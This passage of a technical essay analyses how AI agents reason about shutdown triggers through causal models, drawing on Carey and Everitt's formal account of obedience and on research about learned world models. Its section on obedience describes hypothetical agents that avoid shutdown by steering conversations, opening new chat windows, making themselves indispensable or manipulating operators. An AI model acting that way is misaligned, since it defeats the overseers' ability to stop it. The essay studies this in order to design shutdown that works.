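Suppose the engineers treat the trigger as exogenous because a quantum source drives it, but they have overlooked power surges. A surge occurs on one day in 10,000. Half of all surges set off the trigger, and four in five disable the relay, whether or not the trigger fires. The quantum source sets off the trigger on one day in 100,000, and the relay fails only if a surge has disabled it.

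In 100,000 days, surges set off the trigger about five times and the source sets it off about once. The relay works after the source's firing and after one of the five surges, so about a third of these firings lead to a shutdown. If someone sets the trigger on an ordinary day, the relay fails only if a surge damages it that day, which has a probability of 0.008%.

| Model | Relay works, do(T = 1) | Relay works, given T = 1 |
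|---|---|---|
| Includes surges | 99.992% | 33% |
| Omits surges, learned from drills | about 100% | about 100% |
| Omits surges, learned from real firings | 33% | 33% |

A model that treats the trigger as exogenous has to give the same figure for setting the trigger as for observing it fire. If the model learned from drills, that figure is almost perfect for setting the trigger but badly wrong for real firings.

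Suppose a shutdown is worth 10 units if it works and 0 if it fails, and the agent can give up 1 unit to switch on a backup that always works. Under do(T = 1), relying on the relay is worth about 10 and the backup is worth 9, so the agent plans to rely on the relay, as would an agent with the correct graph. When the trigger actually fires, the agent with the correct graph infers that there has probably been a surge, lowers the value of relying on the relay to 3.3, and switches on the backup. The agent with the wrong graph doesn't make this inference, so it keeps relying on the relay, and two out of three shutdowns fail. Updating on the firing makes the shutdown work here, whereas in the network example the same kind of update made the agent abandon a plan its designers wanted.

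An agent that learned from real firings has the opposite problem. It blames the trigger for failures that surges cause, so it always plans to use the backup. If engineers installed a surge protector, nearly every firing would lead to a shutdown, but the agent would still expect two in three firings to fail.

Drills are unlikely to expose the omission. In 1,000 drills on randomly chosen days, there is a 92% chance that the relay never fails.

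### Which mistakes matter to each operation

In the network example, changing the chance of tampering from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ reversed the plan of an agent that conditioned, but made almost no difference to an agent that intervened. A mistake about the graph can reverse the intervening agent's plan without affecting the conditioning agent's. Suppose the model has the arrow between tampering and the record backwards, as if a record of a firing attracted intruders. The model still fits the data, and the chance of tampering given T = 1 is still 90.8%. But under do(T = 1), the intervening agent now treats the intruder as an effect of the record, so it also puts the chance of tampering at 90.8%, values the handover at 2.7 and locks the network down.

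Engineers who built the device can trace a signal through its wiring, but nobody knows the rate of tampering to within a factor of ten. Near the trigger, the engineers are therefore more likely to get the causal arrows right than the probabilities, which favours intervening on the trigger over conditioning on it. This advantage shrinks further downstream, where the effects pass through operators, customers and the electricity grid, and the arrows are partly guesswork.

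An agent still needs some probabilities to predict the results of an intervention. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) cite a theorem that neither observed probabilities nor causal assumptions alone determine the results of interventions. They compared language models' answers with ten datasets about the US population, asking, for example, whether a person of a given age had ever used marijuana. The models did poorly overall, and the researchers conclude that the models' knowledge of interventions must also be limited.

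An agent that intervenes on the shutdown trigger T calculates do(T = 1), which removes the factor describing how T depends on its causes. The agent can therefore be wrong about that factor and still get the right answer, but it needs accurate probabilities for the effects of T and for the ordinary state of the world. An agent that conditions on T = 1 needs all of these and must also get the removed factor right, so inaccurate probabilities are a bigger problem for conditioning.

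### Learning the effects from random firings

Engineers can fire the trigger at random during training to measure what it does without knowing the causal graph. If a random number generator forces T = 1 in a fraction e of the episodes, the average outcome in those episodes estimates E[u | do(T = 1)]. These forced firings play the same role as Taylor's hidden die. The engineers have to record which firings they forced, because including firings caused by surges would bias the average.

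Intervening on a system can supply information that watching it run normally cannot. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether the model or the planning is to blame when an agent plans with a learned world model and does badly. They construct a family of two-step worlds in which the records of what the agent did are identical, however many episodes it runs, but the split of blame between model and planning differs. The model can even be exactly right about everything the agent has tried and wrong only about actions it has never tried.

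If the trigger never fires in training, any prediction about what follows a firing fits the data equally well. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about physical parameters. Without a restriction on how a parameter enters the dynamics, no amount of data from inside the training range can determine how the system responds outside it.

The difficulty with random firings is their number. In n episodes, the engineers should expect about n × e forced firings, and with 1,000 episodes and a rate of one in 1,000 there is a 37% chance of getting none. If the outcome varies between episodes with a standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average is

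σ / √(n × e)

With σ = 4 units, the engineers need 256 forced firings to estimate the average to within about half a unit. That takes 25,600 episodes if the trigger is forced to fire in 1% of them, and 256 billion if the rate is 10⁻⁹. Zhu and colleagues prove that the evidence needed to tell a small advantage from a small disadvantage grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so an effect half as large needs four times as many examples.

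The trigger's firing rate in training doesn't have to match its rate in deployment, because setting the trigger has the same effect at any rate, as long as the other mechanisms stay the same. Engineers can force a firing in half of the training episodes and set the real source's rate to 10⁻⁹ afterwards. If outcomes vary equally with and without a firing, one half is the best rate for comparing the two. A rate of 1% would need about 25 times as many episodes for the same precision.

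Even frequent forced firings leave rare combinations almost untested. If engineers force the trigger in 1% of episodes, a forced firing coincides with a power surge about once in a million episodes. To learn what happens then, they would have to anticipate surges and force those too.

### Obedience in a structural causal model

Carey and Everitt give the most complete formal account of what the model has to represent. They use structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random term of its own. The agent's decisions have no function until it chooses a policy. A shutdown problem is any model of this kind that contains the path

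first decision → request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility

One example is a chatbot whose objective is to keep a person talking. It can use its first decision to steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop. If the person does ask, it can use its second decision to open a new chat window. The model represents the second decision separately from the shutdown because an agent may try to obey and fail, for instance if it has already created other agents that won't stop.

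Carey and Everitt add two conditions to obedience, P(S = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 1. The agent must ensure "vigilance", meaning that people request a shutdown whenever, given what they know, it would be better for them than letting the agent continue. It must also be "cautious", meaning that people could shut it down without expecting to end up worse off than a neutral baseline. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy meeting all three conditions leaves people at or above the baseline on average.

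They also prove a theorem that shows why obedience has to be stated with do(). An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if people would be at least as well off with it as with an immediate shutdown, even if their preferences and requests had been different in any way that left them vigilant. Some of those different preferences would lead to requests that people never make, so statistics about real requests can't establish that an agent meets this condition.

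Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that picks the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the three conditions. The algorithm is only as reliable as the model that supplies the probabilities. In the surge example, the relay works 99.992% of the time under do(T = 1), so the system is slightly disobedient by their definition. If the model omitted surges, the figure would be 100% and the algorithm would accept the system. Two of the conditions also refer to what people really value, which designers would have to approximate. Even with a correct graph, an agent using the do() scheme can still behave badly. In a case Carey and Everitt construct, such an agent manipulates its operator because the manipulation itself earns a reward.

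### Do capable agents have to learn causal models?

Carey and Everitt expect that agents will need causal models in order to obey reliably. Some theorems suggest that sufficiently capable agents will have them anyway. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision and still does nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of changes to its environment. They prove that anyone who knows its decisions after every such change can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. In the proof, they mix two changes in varying proportions to find where the agent's best decision switches, then calculate the underlying probabilities from those switching points. For example, a doctor who still makes good decisions after moving to a ward where every patient has received a new drug must know roughly how the drug, the diseases and the symptoms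 affect one another.

The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the agent knows which change has occurred and can cope with changes to every relevant variable. If the agent performs less than optimally, weak causal links may be impossible to recover. The original version also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, which excludes an agent that can reach its own shutdown button. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that restriction.

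The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will understand a trigger that has almost never fired. It applies only if the agent handles certain changes well, including setting T = 1. An agent that has performed well only when the trigger didn't fire hasn't met this condition, and may have learned nothing about what the trigger does.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know in order to pursue many different goals in one environment. They assume that the agent can see the complete state of the environment and can achieve sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If a transition between states has probability P, the estimate that one can extract from the agent's behaviour is off by at most

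√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the trigger fires with probability 10⁻⁹ per step, and the agent performs perfectly on sequences of up to 1,001 sub-goals. The agent's estimate of that probability can then be off by as much as 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1,400 times the probability itself. To bring this bound down to 10⁻⁹, the agent would have to handle sequences of about two billion sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may not need to learn rare transitions. A very capable agent could therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand about how often the trigger fires, and that error would ruin its plans if it conditioned on the record.

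The effect of forcing the trigger to fire depends on the transitions that follow, not on how often the trigger fires. Those transitions can be common once the trigger has fired. The theorem covers them too, but only if the agent is equally competent at goals that start from or pass through the fired state. If the trigger fires once in a billion steps, nobody could check that competence without forcing it to fire.

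The result also leaves some causal arrows undetermined. If two variables change in the same time step, almost any transition probabilities are compatible with either variable causing the other, as in the two-graph example. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), drops the assumption that the agent sees everything. A trigger with hidden intruders would violate that assumption.

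### Tests of learned models

In recent experiments, many learned models did badly at predicting the results of interventions. Those interventions were on ordinary variables, which are an easier test than a trigger that has almost never fired.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models on simulated worlds with several agents. Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all were so far off about its size that predicting no effect would have been more accurate. Skill at ordinary forecasting didn't reliably translate into skill at predicting the effects of interventions. GLM-5.3 made the best forecasts of quantities, but another model was better at predicting the direction of effects.

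*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) examines models that predict in a compressed internal representation of their environment. In one test, Vakalis applied the same brief actuator changes to a simulated running cheetah and to three trained copies of a model, then compared the effects on the cheetah's speed five steps later. The current speed could be read from each copy's internal state, yet all three predicted the effects less accurately than a model that always predicted no effect. Their representations moved in roughly the right direction overall, but the part that encoded speed moved in the wrong direction and about twice as far as it should have.

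Other results were less severe. Five copies of another model performed close to the no-effect baseline, and on a second task only one of three copies was clearly worse than the baseline. Vakalis also found that accurate reward predictions can hide such faults. In a family of five models of different sizes, the largest was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting how actions changed the task's variables. Designers who check only an agent's reward predictions could therefore miss a serious error about what its shutdown trigger does.

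Training on interventions helps in some cases. *DoTime* (2026) compared how accurately models predicted the direction of an outcome under intervention and under observation. For two models trained only on observations, the gap between these accuracies did not change when they were given the value set by the intervention. A model trained on interventions was about 8 percentage points more accurate under intervention than under observation. One of the observational models was still the most accurate under intervention, so the 8-point gap shows only that the model trained on interventions distinguished the two situations.

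The closest parallel to a shutdown drill is a test in *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026). Xun trained small language models to answer do() questions about artificial worlds. In these worlds, raising one variable raised a second, but a hidden common cause made the two move in opposite directions. The models saw four records from a world before answering.

| Records the model saw | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
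|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 of 50 worlds | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Training on a higher proportion of interventions didn't correct the direction when the model saw only observations. Removing the observations from a mixed set of records did correct it, which suggests that the model could use the interventions but followed the misleading correlation when it saw both. A larger model with 0.93 billion parameters still made more errors with mixed records than with interventions alone, though far larger models might not.

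Xun calculated that even without misleading data, a perfect learner would get the direction wrong 26% of the time from four interventions, because of chance variation. Averaging over eight independent sets of records reduced this to 9%. A few drills are therefore weak evidence about a trigger's effects, and an agent that also reads years of ordinary logs may give the drills too little weight.
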